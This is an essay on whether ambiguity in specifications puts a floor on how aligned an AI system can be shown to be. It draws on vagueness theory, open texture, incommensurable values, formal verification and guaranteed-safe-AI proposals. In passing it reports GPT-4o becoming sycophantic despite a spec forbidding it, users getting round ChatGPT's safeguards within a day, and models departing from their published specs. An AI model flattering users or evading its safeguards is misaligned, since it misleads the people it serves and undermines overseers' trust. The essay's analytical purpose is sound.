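# Does ambiguity in the specification limit how aligned an AI can be shown to be?

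## What does it mean to show that an AI is aligned, and what would a floor be?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions or values. Developers pursue it mostly through training, for instance by having people compare a model's answers and rewarding the kind they prefer. Showing that a finished system is aligned is a separate task, which requires both evidence and a specification to judge it against. A specification states what the system must and must not do. In *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, a survey of open problems with autonomous systems, Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022) point out that formal proof, runtime monitoring and testing all depend on a specification.

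For some tasks, nobody has such a statement, or people have several that conflict. Some doubt about the system might then remain however much evidence anyone gathers about its behaviour. "Floor" here means that remaining doubt.

### A crisp task and two that are not

Sorting a list of numbers is about as clear as tasks get. *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of the programming textbook *Verified Functional Algorithms*, defines a sorting program as correct if, for every list, the output is in order and is a permutation of the input, meaning it has the same numbers, each as often as before. The second condition rules out a program that always returns an empty list, which would count as perfectly ordered. This definition determines whether any given output is right or wrong for any given input. A specification is crisp if it does this for every case in its scope.

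Verification means checking that a system meets its specification. For sorting, a proof can do this. The chapter uses induction to show that, because inserting a number into an ordered list leaves the list ordered, a program that builds its output by repeated insertion sorts lists of any length. No finite number of tests could establish this. Validation means checking that the specification describes what people want. According to the chapter, one cannot prove that a specification is right, because the requirement starts as an informal idea in someone's mind. Writing the idea down in two ways ("every neighbouring pair is in order" and "every pair is in order, however far apart") and proving them equivalent does build confidence, and few people would ask for more with sorting.

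The designer of a car that must notice pedestrians has to decide who counts as one, and it is unclear whether a child on a scooter does, or a mechanic whose legs stick out from under a van. The rules for what the car should do next are also imprecise. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite Rule 163 of the British Highway Code, which tells an overtaking driver to return to the left promptly without cutting in. Learner drivers pick up what that means from special cases, and much of the driving test checks whether they interpret the rules as other people do. This imprecision is easy to underestimate. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) say a designer can precisely describe the task of picking out the traffic lights in a CAPTCHA (a picture puzzle that websites use to screen out bots) without much trouble, but it can be unclear whether the pole counts as part of the light.

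In the last task, a woman asks an AI assistant for advice on whether to move her father into care. He has started to fall at home, he wants to stay there, and she is worn out. The assistant recommends the move. Whether that is right depends on how much his wish weighs against his safety, and on whether her exhaustion counts at all. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises the general question of whether an assistant should consider only its user or also other people's goals and well-being, and leaves it open. Facts such as how bad the falls are or what the care home is like would help, but thoughtful people might disagree even if they knew all of them. Ambiguity is task-inherent when it remains after more facts, more time and more careful wording, because the task does not settle the answer. Theories of vagueness differ on whether such cases have a hidden right answer.

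Engineers build an assurance case when no proof is available. ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering*, an international standard, requires an assurance case to have a top-level claim that a system has some property, a structured argument for that claim, and supporting evidence and explicit assumptions. It sets no requirement on the quality of these parts. Unlike "this program sorts every list", the claim "this assistant gives good advice about care" has no definite content until someone states what good advice would be. An honest assurance case includes that statement among its assumptions, where a critic can reject it.

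### Being aligned, and aligned with what

A companion standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), distinguishes achieving a claim from showing that it has been achieved. An assistant might give excellent advice for years without anyone being able to show that the advice is excellent. Good or bad results don't establish whether a system is aligned either. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, observes that an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one can happen to cause none. He wants people to set the target in advance, much as negligence law judges an act by what the person could have known at the time. Otherwise, almost any bad outcome can be called "unintended" afterwards.

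Showing that an AI is aligned also requires choosing a target for alignment. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) separates the technical problem of encoding values in a machine from the normative problem of choosing them. It distinguishes six possible targets: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. The question about a floor changes most depending on whether alignment means meeting a written specification, doing what the user intends, or serving people's values.

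Some developers publish a document on how their models should behave, called a model spec or a constitution. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) measured how well OpenAI's models follow OpenAI's document, using 596 prompts that cover 225 of its clauses. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts and GPT-5 Thinking on 89%. If alignment means this kind of compliance, then the ambiguity is in the document's text, which the developer can amend.

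If alignment means doing what the user intends, the user often knows what the request leaves out, and the assistant can ask. The daughter may want only a comparison of costs. But Großmann notes that "intention" may refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed, and these can differ. The daughter may also be asking because she has not formed an intention yet. And an assistant could do exactly what she intends and still do wrong, since people can intend harmful or misinformed things. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) records this objection in its survey of alignment goals.

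If an AI is meant to align with people's values, no one person's answer settles the father's case, because he has values too. Gabriel proposes looking for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than for the true morality. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming a single correct value system, but objects that it moves the problem to defining a fair process. The objection seems right, but the move may still be worth making, because people who cannot agree on the father's case might agree on who should decide it.

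Developers mix the three meanings of alignment. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026, and explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand human intentions and values to judge well in cases their instructions don't cover. Compliance with the document then depends partly on the two looser senses of alignment, so disagreement about values also affects what counts as compliance.

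### Four sources of doubt

Someone might doubt that the care assistant is aligned because nobody has settled how it should behave, because that is settled but not written down, because the assistant falls short of it, or because there is too little evidence to tell. Only the first reason bears on whether ambiguity sets a floor. The other three are common, serious and easy to mistake for the first.

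Unwritten requirements produce a semantic gap, an engineering term for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification says. Rudner and Toner describe it with three levels. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, the design specification is the objective the designer gives the system, and the revealed specification is what the system does. For example, Amazon built a tool to rate job applicants' résumés and trained it on the résumés of people it had hired before. The company presumably wanted strong candidates, but the objective rewarded similarity to past hires, and the tool marked down résumés with phrases like "women's chess club captain". A better objective would have narrowed the gap. The three levels require an ideal specification, however, and there is none when the wanted behaviour is unsettled.

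A model's failure to follow its specification is a separate problem from ambiguity in the specification. *SpecEval* (2025) cites the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, even though OpenAI's Model Spec already clearly prohibited sycophancy. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives four reasons why its models depart from the document: training lags behind revisions, training sometimes teaches the wrong thing by accident, no training covers every situation, and models generalise in ways their developers did not intend. Making the document perfectly clear would not remove any of these causes.

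Evidence can fall short because there is too little of it or because it is the wrong kind. Guo and Wolfe acknowledge the first problem, describing their own test as a low-resolution view made up of everyday requests and no adversarial ones. *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* (2026) illustrates the second. It analyses systems in which reviewers' ideology affects their ratings, and proves that the same table of ratings can fit two opposite orderings of quality, depending on which ideology one takes as neutral. More ratings would not show which ordering is right. A true ordering does exist within that model, though, and learning from another source who is neutral would reveal it.

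*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves that no universal procedure can certify highly expressive AI systems infallibly, completely and tractably. The proof assumes that the property being checked is exactly defined, so the limit would hold even if the specification were unambiguous. The result applies only to procedures meant to work on every system, so it is still possible to prove that a particular sorting program is correct.

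In the remaining case, the target itself is unsettled. Großmann calls deciding what the target should be the normative problem, and separates it from the epistemic problem of finding out what people want and what actions will lead to. He adds a dynamic problem, which is that the target changes, partly because AI systems influence what people value, so a question settled today may reopen. OpenAI concedes the normative problem. It writes that its models often work where people do not all agree on a single morally correct answer, and that intelligence alone does not determine which tradeoffs to make. If so, more capable models will not remove this doubt just by being more capable.

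### The contested share

An admissible reading is a way of making an ambiguous specification precise that informed, reasonable people could accept. Each admissible reading is crisp, so it marks every output right or wrong. Take the cases a system will meet, in the proportions in which it will meet them, and divide its outputs into three shares:

- *a*, the share that is right on every admissible reading;
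- *b*, the share that is wrong on every admissible reading;
- *c*, the share that is right on one admissible reading and wrong on another.

Every output falls into exactly one of these, so *a* + *b* + *c* = 1. If the assistant tells the daughter the correct fee for a care home, that belongs to *a*. If it invents a law that requires her to house her father, that belongs to *b*. The recommendation to move him against his wishes is a contested case, so it belongs to *c*.

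On any one reading, the system is right in at least the share *a*, since those outputs pass on all readings, and in at most 1 − *b*, or *a* + *c*, since the outputs in *b* fail on all of them. An assessor with no grounds for preferring one reading can therefore show only that alignment lies between *a* and *a* + *c*. These are outer limits, and the actual range can be narrower. For example, if there are only two readings, and half of the contested outputs pass on one while the other half pass on the other, both readings give a score of *a* + *c*/2. The assessor then knows the score but not which contested outputs are right.

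More tests improve the estimates of the three shares. With *n* randomly drawn cases, the sampling error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, so four times the testing halves it. More testing doesn't change the share *c* itself, but changing the system can. An assistant that set out the considerations on each side and left the choice to the daughter might satisfy readings that would disagree about a flat recommendation. Changing the set of admissible readings can also change *c*. This is a weakness of the notation, because someone has to judge who counts as informed and reasonable, and a judge who counts more people will find a larger *c* in the same outputs.

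Measuring *c*, the contested share, requires a question that lets raters accept more than one answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies rating tasks in which several answers may be correct, such as whether a reply is helpful or a comment toxic. It compares forced choice, where the rater must pick yes or no, with a format where the rater selects every reasonable answer. In the second format, "yes", "no" and "both" correspond roughly to *a*, *b* and *c*. The match is only rough because a case is also contested when one careful rater answers a firm yes and another a firm no. Forced choice hides the contested share because a rater who would accept both answers has to pick one, and the record looks the same as that of a rater who had no doubt. The paper also separates a rater's considered answer from a lapse of attention,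 which is noise and does not belong in *c*.

Many published scores have this form. In the test of OpenAI's Model Spec, an automated grader scores each response five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and Guo and Wolfe count a median of 6 or 7 as compliant and anything lower as a failure. They checked their scoring guides by comparing the verdicts with human labels, and where the two disagreed, they looked for an error in the guide, in the grader's interpretation or in the label. They did not allow for prompts that the Model Spec leaves open. There may be few of those among the 596, but any that exist are counted as compliant or as failures in the 89% score without being identified. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, similarly complains that many of the October revision's new examples have overdetermined answers and do not teach the reader what to do in difficult cases. Such examples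 illustrate *a* and *b* but do not change *c*.

### Three senses of floor

Even with unlimited testing, an assessor could guarantee only the share *a*, leaving *c* as the remaining doubt. A floor on doubt is therefore also a ceiling on how aligned an AI can be shown to be. How firm the floor is depends on why *c* stays above zero.

A floor in principle exists if contested cases would remain under every possible specification faithful to what people want, which requires task-inherent ambiguity. A floor relative to one written specification is weaker, because another text might settle the cases that this one leaves open. OpenAI lists ambiguities that lead reasonable interpreters to different behaviour among its regular grounds for revising the Model Spec. A revision can resolve an ambiguity by finding out what people had wanted all along, or by decree. Suppose a developer decreed that its assistants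 must always put an elderly parent's stated wish first. The contested share of the care cases could drop to zero when measured against the amended document, but it would not change when measured against people's values, because those who disagreed before the decree would still disagree.

There is a practical floor because nobody has the time or money to settle every case, even if each one could be settled. Guo and Wolfe found that a short scoring guide for each prompt made their grading more accurate, and they say it added little human work. At least one researcher reviewed every prompt, which is feasible for 596 prompts but not for every conversation a popular assistant has. The work required may shrink, since models such as GPT-5 already helped write the guides.

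## Are there tasks for which no crisp specification exists?

Some specifications are missing only because nobody has paid for the work. But *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from Galois, a company that specifies and checks software mathematically, argues that for most systems nobody could write a precise and coherent specification. It illustrates the difference with two imagined alien invasions. In the first, the aliens will spare humanity if it produces a verified version of GCC, a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions), within a year. That would be absurdly expensive, but people know how to do it because they have verified a compiler before. In the second, the aliens want a verified web browser, and nobody can begin because nobody can state formally what a web browser is.

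### Unwritten and unwritable

The essay lists five features that useful formal specifications tend to share. They use fairly simple mathematics, and people can reason with them to understand the system. They describe what happens at a clear boundary between the system and its surroundings. Designers and users agree that the system should match them, and they change little when the system changes. Such specifications suit compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers (programs that read structured data) and microkernels (the minimal cores of some operating systems), which are also where formal verification has succeeded. Sorting has all five features. Advice about an elderly father's care lacks at least two, because people disagree about it and nobody has set a clear boundary on whose interests it covers.

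Most systems have many informal specifications, all incomplete and all different. When the essay's author asks clients for theirs, one may produce two slides and another 7,000 pages of loosely structured prose. If Galois then finds that the system and the document conflict, clients often reply that it doesn't matter, or that they changed the behaviour six months ago. Sometimes the author asks whether a specification should allow some odd behaviour and the client has never thought about it, so there is no requirement yet for an engineer to write down.

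In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, counted a problem as well structured only if, among other things, it has a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution. Designing a house has no such criterion at the outset, and the architect and client work out what they want as they go. A crisp specification may therefore exist only at the end of a project. Doubt about what the client wants shrinks as the design proceeds, although two architects might lead the same client to different houses, and the client might be happy with either.

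The essay's main example is the PDF format. The PDF Association maintains a standard for it, and a billion devices can open the files. But people blame the software when a file fails to open, so every PDF reader tries to repair files that break the standard, and each repairs them a little differently. In a large collection of PDFs, some files conform tightly to the standard and some are known attacks, but nobody can say whether the majority are good or bad. Galois spent several years formalising PDF for SafeDocs, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA, and built a new language for the purpose. The resulting specification described neither how real PDF readers behave nor what people agreed was correct behaviour.

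The essay goes too far in concluding that PDF does not exist as a category anyone could formalise. Anyone could write a precise definition that rejects every file with the slightest fault, but the makers of PDF readers would ignore it. They lack a definition that is both precise and accepted, and they could probably agree on one, since few people care on principle how software repairs a broken file. The essay also concedes in a footnote that compilers and similar programs are easy to specify only because of half a century of work on the tools. Some specifications that seem impossible to write may therefore just not have been written yet. To show that some ambiguity is unavoidable in principle, one would need an obstacle that neither better tools nor this kind of agreement would remove, and philosophers have proposed several.

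### Vague words

A word is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes two kinds of borderline case, using the example of a boy who may be obese. He is a relative borderline case if people can't tell by looking but could tell by some other method, such as dividing his weight by the square of his height. He is an absolute borderline case if no possible method of inquiry would settle it. Only absolute borderline cases could support a floor in principle. Philosophers disagree about what makes a case absolute, and their main theories have different consequences for AI.

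Epistemicists hold that every vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can find. On their view, a person stops being a child on a particular day. Timothy Williamson, who defends this position, thinks the boundary depends on how many speakers use the word, which makes it as hard to predict as the weather months ahead. If he is right, every output of an AI is either right or wrong, and vagueness limits only what people can know about the AI's alignment. An AI could then be perfectly aligned without anyone being able to show it.

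Other philosophers think that the way people use the word doesn't settle the case. Supervaluationists count a statement as true if it is true on every admissible way of making its words precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. The three shares *a*, *b* and *c* have the same structure, with contested outputs corresponding to statements that are neither true nor false. Speakers can always stipulate a sharper meaning, but they then answer a different question. If someone cuts one head off a two-headed man, for example, defining "decapitate" as "remove a head" implies that he has been decapitated, but it doesn't settle whether he has been decapitated in the sense people were asking about. A developer who settles a contested case by stipulation does much the same.

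A third group holds that the world itself is indeterminate, in which case neither more facts nor better wording would remove the indeterminacy. Gareth Evans published a short proof in 1978 that no object can be vague, but philosophers still argue over its assumptions.

In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) connect these theories to ways of building AI. They link epistemicism to preference learning, which treats human preferences as something definite to discover from behaviour. They link indeterminacy in the world to value pluralism and to critics who reject some systems outright. Unsettled meaning is linked to fairness research, which has many competing definitions of fairness. These links are loose, since an engineer can use preference learning without believing in hidden boundaries. Their distinction between normative uncertainty and normative indeterminacy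 is more useful. More data helps with normative uncertainty, which concerns features of the environment that a system has yet to learn, but not with normative indeterminacy, where people have no prior standard or consensus for the system to learn.

An assessor doesn't need to choose between the theories, because all of them imply that no amount of evidence about an AI's behaviour can show whether its output is right in an absolute borderline case. Measurement is still a problem, though, because "borderline" seems to have borderline cases too. Twilight, for example, lies between day and night, but nobody can say exactly when it begins. "Admissible" is presumably just as vague, and if so, the contested share has no exact size.

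### Cases nobody foresaw

Even a word with no borderline cases today may acquire some. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this open texture. Margalit's *Open Texture* summarises his argument that no set of rules can fix how an empirical term applies in every possible situation, because nobody can imagine every possible situation. Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart* recalls some of Waismann's examples, including a cat that grows to a gigantic size and a friend who keeps disappearing. More exact rules can settle the borderline cases people know about, but not the ones nobody has thought of.

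The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law. A rule that bans vehicles from a park has a core of clear cases, such as cars, and a penumbra of doubtful ones, such as roller skates. His critic Lon Fuller asked about a working truck that people want to mount in the park as a war memorial. Schauer (2008) explains in *Vehicles in the Park* that Fuller was attacking the core. The truck is plainly a vehicle in ordinary speech, yet Fuller thought no one could tell whether the rule banned it without knowing the rule's purpose. An AI that follows the clear wording of its specification could go wrong in the same way. Hart also believed that legal rules always remain open to unforeseen exceptions, because law has an open texture beyond that of its language. Schauer (2011) rejects this view in *On the Open Texture of Law*. If he is right, people who write a specification can rule out unwritten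 exceptions and accept that the rules will sometimes give bad results.

A specification for sorting can cover every case because every possible input is a list of numbers. The situations a car may meet on the road have no such limit, so no specification written today can be crisp about all of them. This open texture matters to anyone who certifies the car in advance. But people may still agree on what the car should do when an unforeseen case arrives. When electric scooters appeared on the roads, for example, people easily decided that cars should avoid the riders.

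### Values that resist ranking

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, retells Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a wartime student who must either join the Free French forces or stay with his mother. Neither option seems better to him. Philosophers test whether such options are equal by slightly improving one of them. If the student's options were exactly equal, a slightly greater contribution to the war would make fighting the better choice. He still has no preference after this improvement, so Wang concludes that the options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Wang adds that the student would remain torn even if he could predict exactly what would follow from each choice.

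Philosophers have also explained such cases in other ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, some think that people merely lack knowledge, and John Broome thinks that "better than" is vague. *The small improvement argument* (2008) supports part of Broome's case by arguing that the test cannot distinguish incomparable options from vaguely ranked ones. Ruth Chang proposes a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, called "on a par", and holds that Mozart and Michelangelo are on a par in creativity. To show that they are comparable, she imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. The last sculptor is comparable with Mozart, and she finds it implausible that one small step in the series could turn comparable artists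 into incomparable ones.

A specification can be crisp even when the options are incommensurable, because it can permit both. Włodek Rabinowicz defines two things as on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. If every admissible reading treated the father's move and his staying at home as on a par, recommending either would be right on all readings, and the output would belong to *a*. The case is contested because some people put his wish first, some put his safety first, and others refuse to rank them.

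People can also have several crisp specifications and no agreed way to choose between them. Wang describes a study by Bertsimas and colleagues of how far donated livers should travel. Sharing livers over a wider area gives sicker patients a fairer chance, but the longer journeys put the organs at risk. The researchers simulated hundreds of policies, each of which unambiguously ranks the candidates for every liver. They discarded any policy that did worse than another on some measure and no better on the rest, and left policymakers to choose among those that remained.

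In some cases people's principles contradict one another. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) draws on population ethics, which compares outcomes that contain different people or different numbers of people. Gustaf Arrhenius proved that every complete ranking of populations violates at least one of several appealing principles. One is that a vast population with lives barely worth living cannot be better than a smaller, very happy one. Another is that a population is better than an equally large one if everyone in it is happier. The proofs construct a series of populations for which the principles imply both that each is at least as good as the one before and that the first is better than the last, which is a contradiction.

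Eckersley suggests giving machines uncertain goals instead of a single complete ranking. One version leaves some pairs unranked. He proves that at least two pairs in the cycle must be unranked, because if only one were, the other comparisons would imply its ranking. Another version assigns probabilities to rankings. Any ranking breaks at least one of the *n* requirements in a cycle, so the probabilities of breaking each requirement add up to at least 1. At least one of those probabilities must therefore be 1/*n* or more, which is 25% for a cycle of four.

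Both bounds assume that all the principles must be kept. Some philosophers give one up and accept the vast population, which makes a complete ranking possible. Eckersley's theorems therefore allow crisp specifications, but each will offend someone who holds the principle it drops. He thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into a machine while people disagree so much about it. The theorems also concern ranking whole populations, which an adviser on care homes rarely has to do, although Eckersley argues that the same tensions already affect decisions such as how to allocate doctors' time.

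Chang developed her account for a single person making a choice. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an earlier version of the paper by Dobbe and colleagues, quotes her view that someone whose reasons for the options are on a par can create a new reason by committing to one of them. Sartre's student could do that, but a developer who commits on behalf of a daughter and her father is deciding for people who may object. Dobbe and colleagues therefore call such choices political and want developers to treat dissent as feedback on the specification.

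### A test for task-inherent ambiguity

The definition of task-inherent ambiguity suggests a test. Informed judges get every fact they ask for and argue until nobody is changing their mind. They can then rewrite the specification, provided they all accept the new text as faithful to what they want from the task. If they still disagree about the output, the ambiguity is probably task-inherent.

The condition on rewriting rules out decrees that some judges reject, but it allows conventions that they all accept. The makers of PDF readers could all accept one rule for repairing broken files if the cost of changing their programs were not an obstacle, so that ambiguity is not task-inherent. A case also counts as uncontested if the judges agree that two different outputs are both acceptable.

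We can only say that a task is "probably" inherently ambiguous, because continued disagreement supports that claim without proving it, while agreement would refute it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives examples of questions that people gave up on too early. A snake's tail begins where its rib cage ends, though it may seem that nobody could say where it begins. Many physicists stopped asking whether heat is the absence of cold or cold the absence of heat after Ernst Mach mocked the question as having no answer.

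A closer look settles most doubts in perception, such as whether a shape in the fog is a person or a plastic bag. With the child on a scooter and the mechanic under the van, everyone can see what is there but may still wonder whether "pedestrian" is the right word. Rewording works here, because the car has to recognise pedestrians so that it doesn't hit them, and nearly everyone would accept "any person on or near the road" as a better statement of what they wanted. Whether the pole is part of the traffic light hardly matters to a driver, so a convention would do.

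Some ambiguity remains when the car has to act on what it sees. Reasonable people may disagree about whether it should brake hard for a squirrel when another car is close behind. Wang notes that planning software typically adds up safety, comfort, progress and other goals using numerical weights, which engineers adjust in test scenarios. The weights always produce a definite choice, but the specification remains contested, and nobody claims that the weights express a defensible judgement about how to distribute risk.

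Disagreement about the father's case is harder to resolve. Suppose that, with all the facts and after long discussion, some judges still think a competent man may choose to live in his own house despite the danger, and others think his family should not let him. If the specification were reworded to demand advice "in his best interests", the judges would then disagree about whether his interests include getting his way. Any wording that settled the matter would impose one side's view on the other. As far as anyone can tell without running the test, a flat recommendation in this case is ambiguous because of the task itself.

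Much other advice about care is not contested. The task-inherent share therefore depends on what people ask the assistant to do, and cannot be calculated from philosophy alone.

### Two arguments that every specification must fall short

Two recent papers argue for a much more general limit. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims to prove that no specification of harm can be complete. He uses information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. Let *O* be the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and *I* the information in a system's specification. The mutual information I(O;I) is the amount that the specification reveals about harm:

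I(O;I) = H(O) − H(O|I)

H(O) is the uncertainty about harm before one reads the specification, H(O|I) is the uncertainty left afterwards, and I(O;I) is the difference between the two. Young's theorem is that I(O;I) is always strictly less than H(O) if harm is "external", meaning that something outside the specification defines it. In his proof sketch, Young argues that external harm contains information that the specification lacks. A perfect specification would have I(O;I) = H(O) and so would determine harm completely, which contradicts the claim that it lacks information about harm.

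The first step of the proof assumes its conclusion. A record can be complete even when the thing it records is external to it. Suppose Ann tosses a fair coin and Ben writes down the result correctly. The toss is external to Ben's note, since nothing he writes affects how the coin lands. Yet anyone who reads the note knows the result, so H(O|I) = 0 and the note carries the full bit. The definition of sorting is another example, because it captures an idea that began in someone's head. Young compares a specification to a map, which never contains everything about its territory, but a map can still show correctly which side of a border every town is on.

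Later in the paper, Young writes the relation as I(O;I) ≤ H(O). This holds for any two variables, so it doesn't imply a gap. A strict gap exists exactly when H(O|I) is above zero, which means that someone who knew the whole specification would still be unsure about some cases. A specification that is too short guarantees such a gap. A specification of *k* bits can carry at most *k* bits of information about anything, so it would leave something out if a full table of what is harmful could not be compressed to that length. Nobody has shown that harm is too irregular to compress that far, and a longer specification would reduce the shortfall.

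Young's semantic entropy is a better approach. He treats a word such as "harm" as having several possible meanings, each with a probability, and measures how widely the probability is spread. If two meanings give opposite verdicts on some of the cases a system will meet, and the text does not specify which one applies, it leaves those verdicts open. If a share *c* of cases is contested and the two meanings are equally likely, the remaining uncertainty averages *c* bits per case. This result is sound, but it assumes that contested cases exist, so it cannot prove that they do.

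Young suggests estimating H(O) from how much people disagree about what is harmful, but entropy measures how mixed the verdicts are, not how much people disagree about them. He imagines 1,000 medical triage scenarios with an H(O) of 0.8 bits. H(O) would also be about 0.8 bits if everyone agreed on every scenario and about a quarter of them were harmful. The theorem also assumes that a true classification exists, so it doesn't cover cases in which the task leaves the answer open. Young admits that critics could challenge his assumptions about external reference.

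In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues on philosophical rather than mathematical grounds that optimising an AI towards a formal statement of values cannot, by itself, keep the AI aligned as it becomes more capable and meets new situations. He gives three reasons. Facts about what people choose do not imply what anyone ought to do. Human values are plural and often incommensurable. And AI systems change the world in ways that make any fixed statement of values out of date.

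The gap between facts and norms is a good reason not to infer values directly from people's choices, which fit many different sets of values anyway. But people can also state norms. Textbook writers stated that a sorted list must be in order, and they did not deduce this from data about programmers. If the gap between facts and norms prevented complete specifications, it would prevent this one too.

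Spizzirri adopts Isaiah Berlin's claim that liberty, equality, mercy and other values share no common scale. If Berlin is right, no single numerical ranking represents human values completely. A specification could leave some options unranked, but Spizzirri replies that the system must still act, so it has to weigh the values anyway, pick arbitrarily or ask a human every time. His objection to arbitrary picking is convincing in some cases but not in others. Wang would happily toss a coin to choose between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but a coin toss seems the wrong way to settle the dilemma of Sartre's student.

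The most persuasive part of Spizzirri's argument resembles open texture, except that the AI itself helps produce the unforeseen cases. Suppose developers train an assistant to get users' consent, meaning their explicit approval. Over time the users grow attached to it and approve things they would otherwise have refused. "Consent" now has two meanings that nobody needed to separate before. Developers can revise the text, but Spizzirri thinks they will always have to revise it again. That seems likely, and it is a reason to put an expiry date on any claim of alignment, but it does not prove that the current specification is wrong about current cases.

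Spizzirri believes the three problems are worse together because solving any one requires solving the others first. For example, learning values from data requires that the data converge, and plural values prevent that. This shows at most that a method which must solve all three completely will fail. It doesn't show how many of a system's outputs are affected, and a developer could still write a specification whose verdicts people accept in nearly every case. Spizzirri describes his result as a ceiling on these methods and grants that they make systems more helpful and honest. He hopes that AI systems can instead develop values through interaction, but he concedes that checking such values would be at least as hard.

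### Undecidable is not the same as ambiguous

Young compares his result to the halting problem, the best-known example of undecidability. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. "This program stops" is still a crisp specification, because each program either stops or runs forever on a given input. The proof that no universal procedure can certify highly expressive AI systems likewise identifies a limit on checking rather than on specification. People can often avoid such limits by using only simpler programs, or by building each program together with a proof that it works.

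Young also appeals to Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability. He conjectures that an AI with an ambiguous specification can never fully trust its own criteria. But an outside assessor with stronger assumptions can sometimes prove what the system cannot prove about itself. The theorem also applies just as much to systems that reason only about arithmetic, where the meaning of the claims is not in dispute.

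Simplifying a program does not make its specification less ambiguous. If an assistant answered every question about an elderly parent with the same sentence recommending a care home, anyone could predict its answers, and a proof of its behaviour would take one line. People would still disagree about whether it had given the right advice to a daughter who asked.

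## What can formal verification prove when the specification is incomplete?

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes formal verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system (*S*), a model of its environment (*E*) and a property the system should have (*Φ*). A program called a verifier determines whether *S* always satisfies *Φ* in *E*. If *S* can violate *Φ*, the verifier usually produces a counterexample, which is a sequence of events that leads to a violation. If *S* always satisfies *Φ*, some verifiers also produce a proof that other people can check.

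### A proof about a braking car

Suppose engineers want to prove that a car never comes within 2 metres of an obstacle. In their model of the car, it travels at 10 metres per second, starts braking half a second after it detects an obstacle, and then slows by 5 metres per second every second. In their model of the environment, obstacles stand still and the sensors detect each one from at least 20 metres away. The car covers 10 × 0.5 = 5 metres before it brakes and 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres while braking. It stops after 15 metres, at least 5 metres short of the obstacle, so the property holds.

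On a wet road, the brakes might work only half as well, so the car would need 25 metres to stop and would hit an obstacle 20 metres away. The proof is still correct, but it only covers a dry road. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) therefore assesses any proof offered as safety evidence by how well the verified model matches the real system and whether people can trace its assumptions.

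Engineers who verify simpler systems often deal with an incomplete specification by assuming very little about the environment. A proof about a device driver, for example, can let the surrounding computer do almost anything, including things that would never happen. Seshia and colleagues doubt that this would work in rush-hour traffic. Engineers may be unable to list everything that matters there, and if the other road users in the model could do anything at all, the verifier would report many crashes that no real driver would cause. Seshia and colleagues suggest that a system should instead monitor its assumptions while it runs. For example, a car could measure how well its tyres grip and slow down in the rain.

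Engineers can sometimes also allow for errors in the model of the environment. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a system that provably satisfies its specification for *n* steps in the model will do so in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. For an error rate of one in a thousand and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only about 37%.

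A sensor can detect a wet road, but it can't detect a mistake in the property itself, such as that 2 metres is the wrong distance to require, or that the car should give a wobbling cyclist more room than a hedge. Finding such mistakes requires validation, which the proof assumes has already been done.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want the developers of powerful AI systems to provide this kind of proof, or at least a proven limit on the probability of failure. They think testing alone is too weak. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users found ways round its safeguards within a day. Their alternative, "guaranteed safe AI", combines a world model, which describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, with a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects, and a verifier. These correspond roughly to *E*, *Φ* and the verifier in the procedure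 above, and the AI is *S*. The world model lets the specification cover outcomes as well as outputs. Without one, engineers could prove that a chatbot never prints the name of a certain drug, but not that its advice rarely injures anyone.

The paper ranks safety specifications by how much safety each kind would provide if it succeeded:

- Level 0: there is no specification.
- Level 1: a group of people judge the system by their intuitions and preferences.
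- Level 2: the specification is in ordinary language, and a black-box AI interprets it.
- Level 3: people write formal rules by hand for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise.
- Level 4: the specification is a logical formula, but neural networks recognise some of the concepts in it.
- Level 5: an AI composes the specification from parts, and people audit every part.
- Level 6: people write formal rules by hand for broad properties that are very hard to formalise.
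- Level 7: the specification covers everything people might want in every context.

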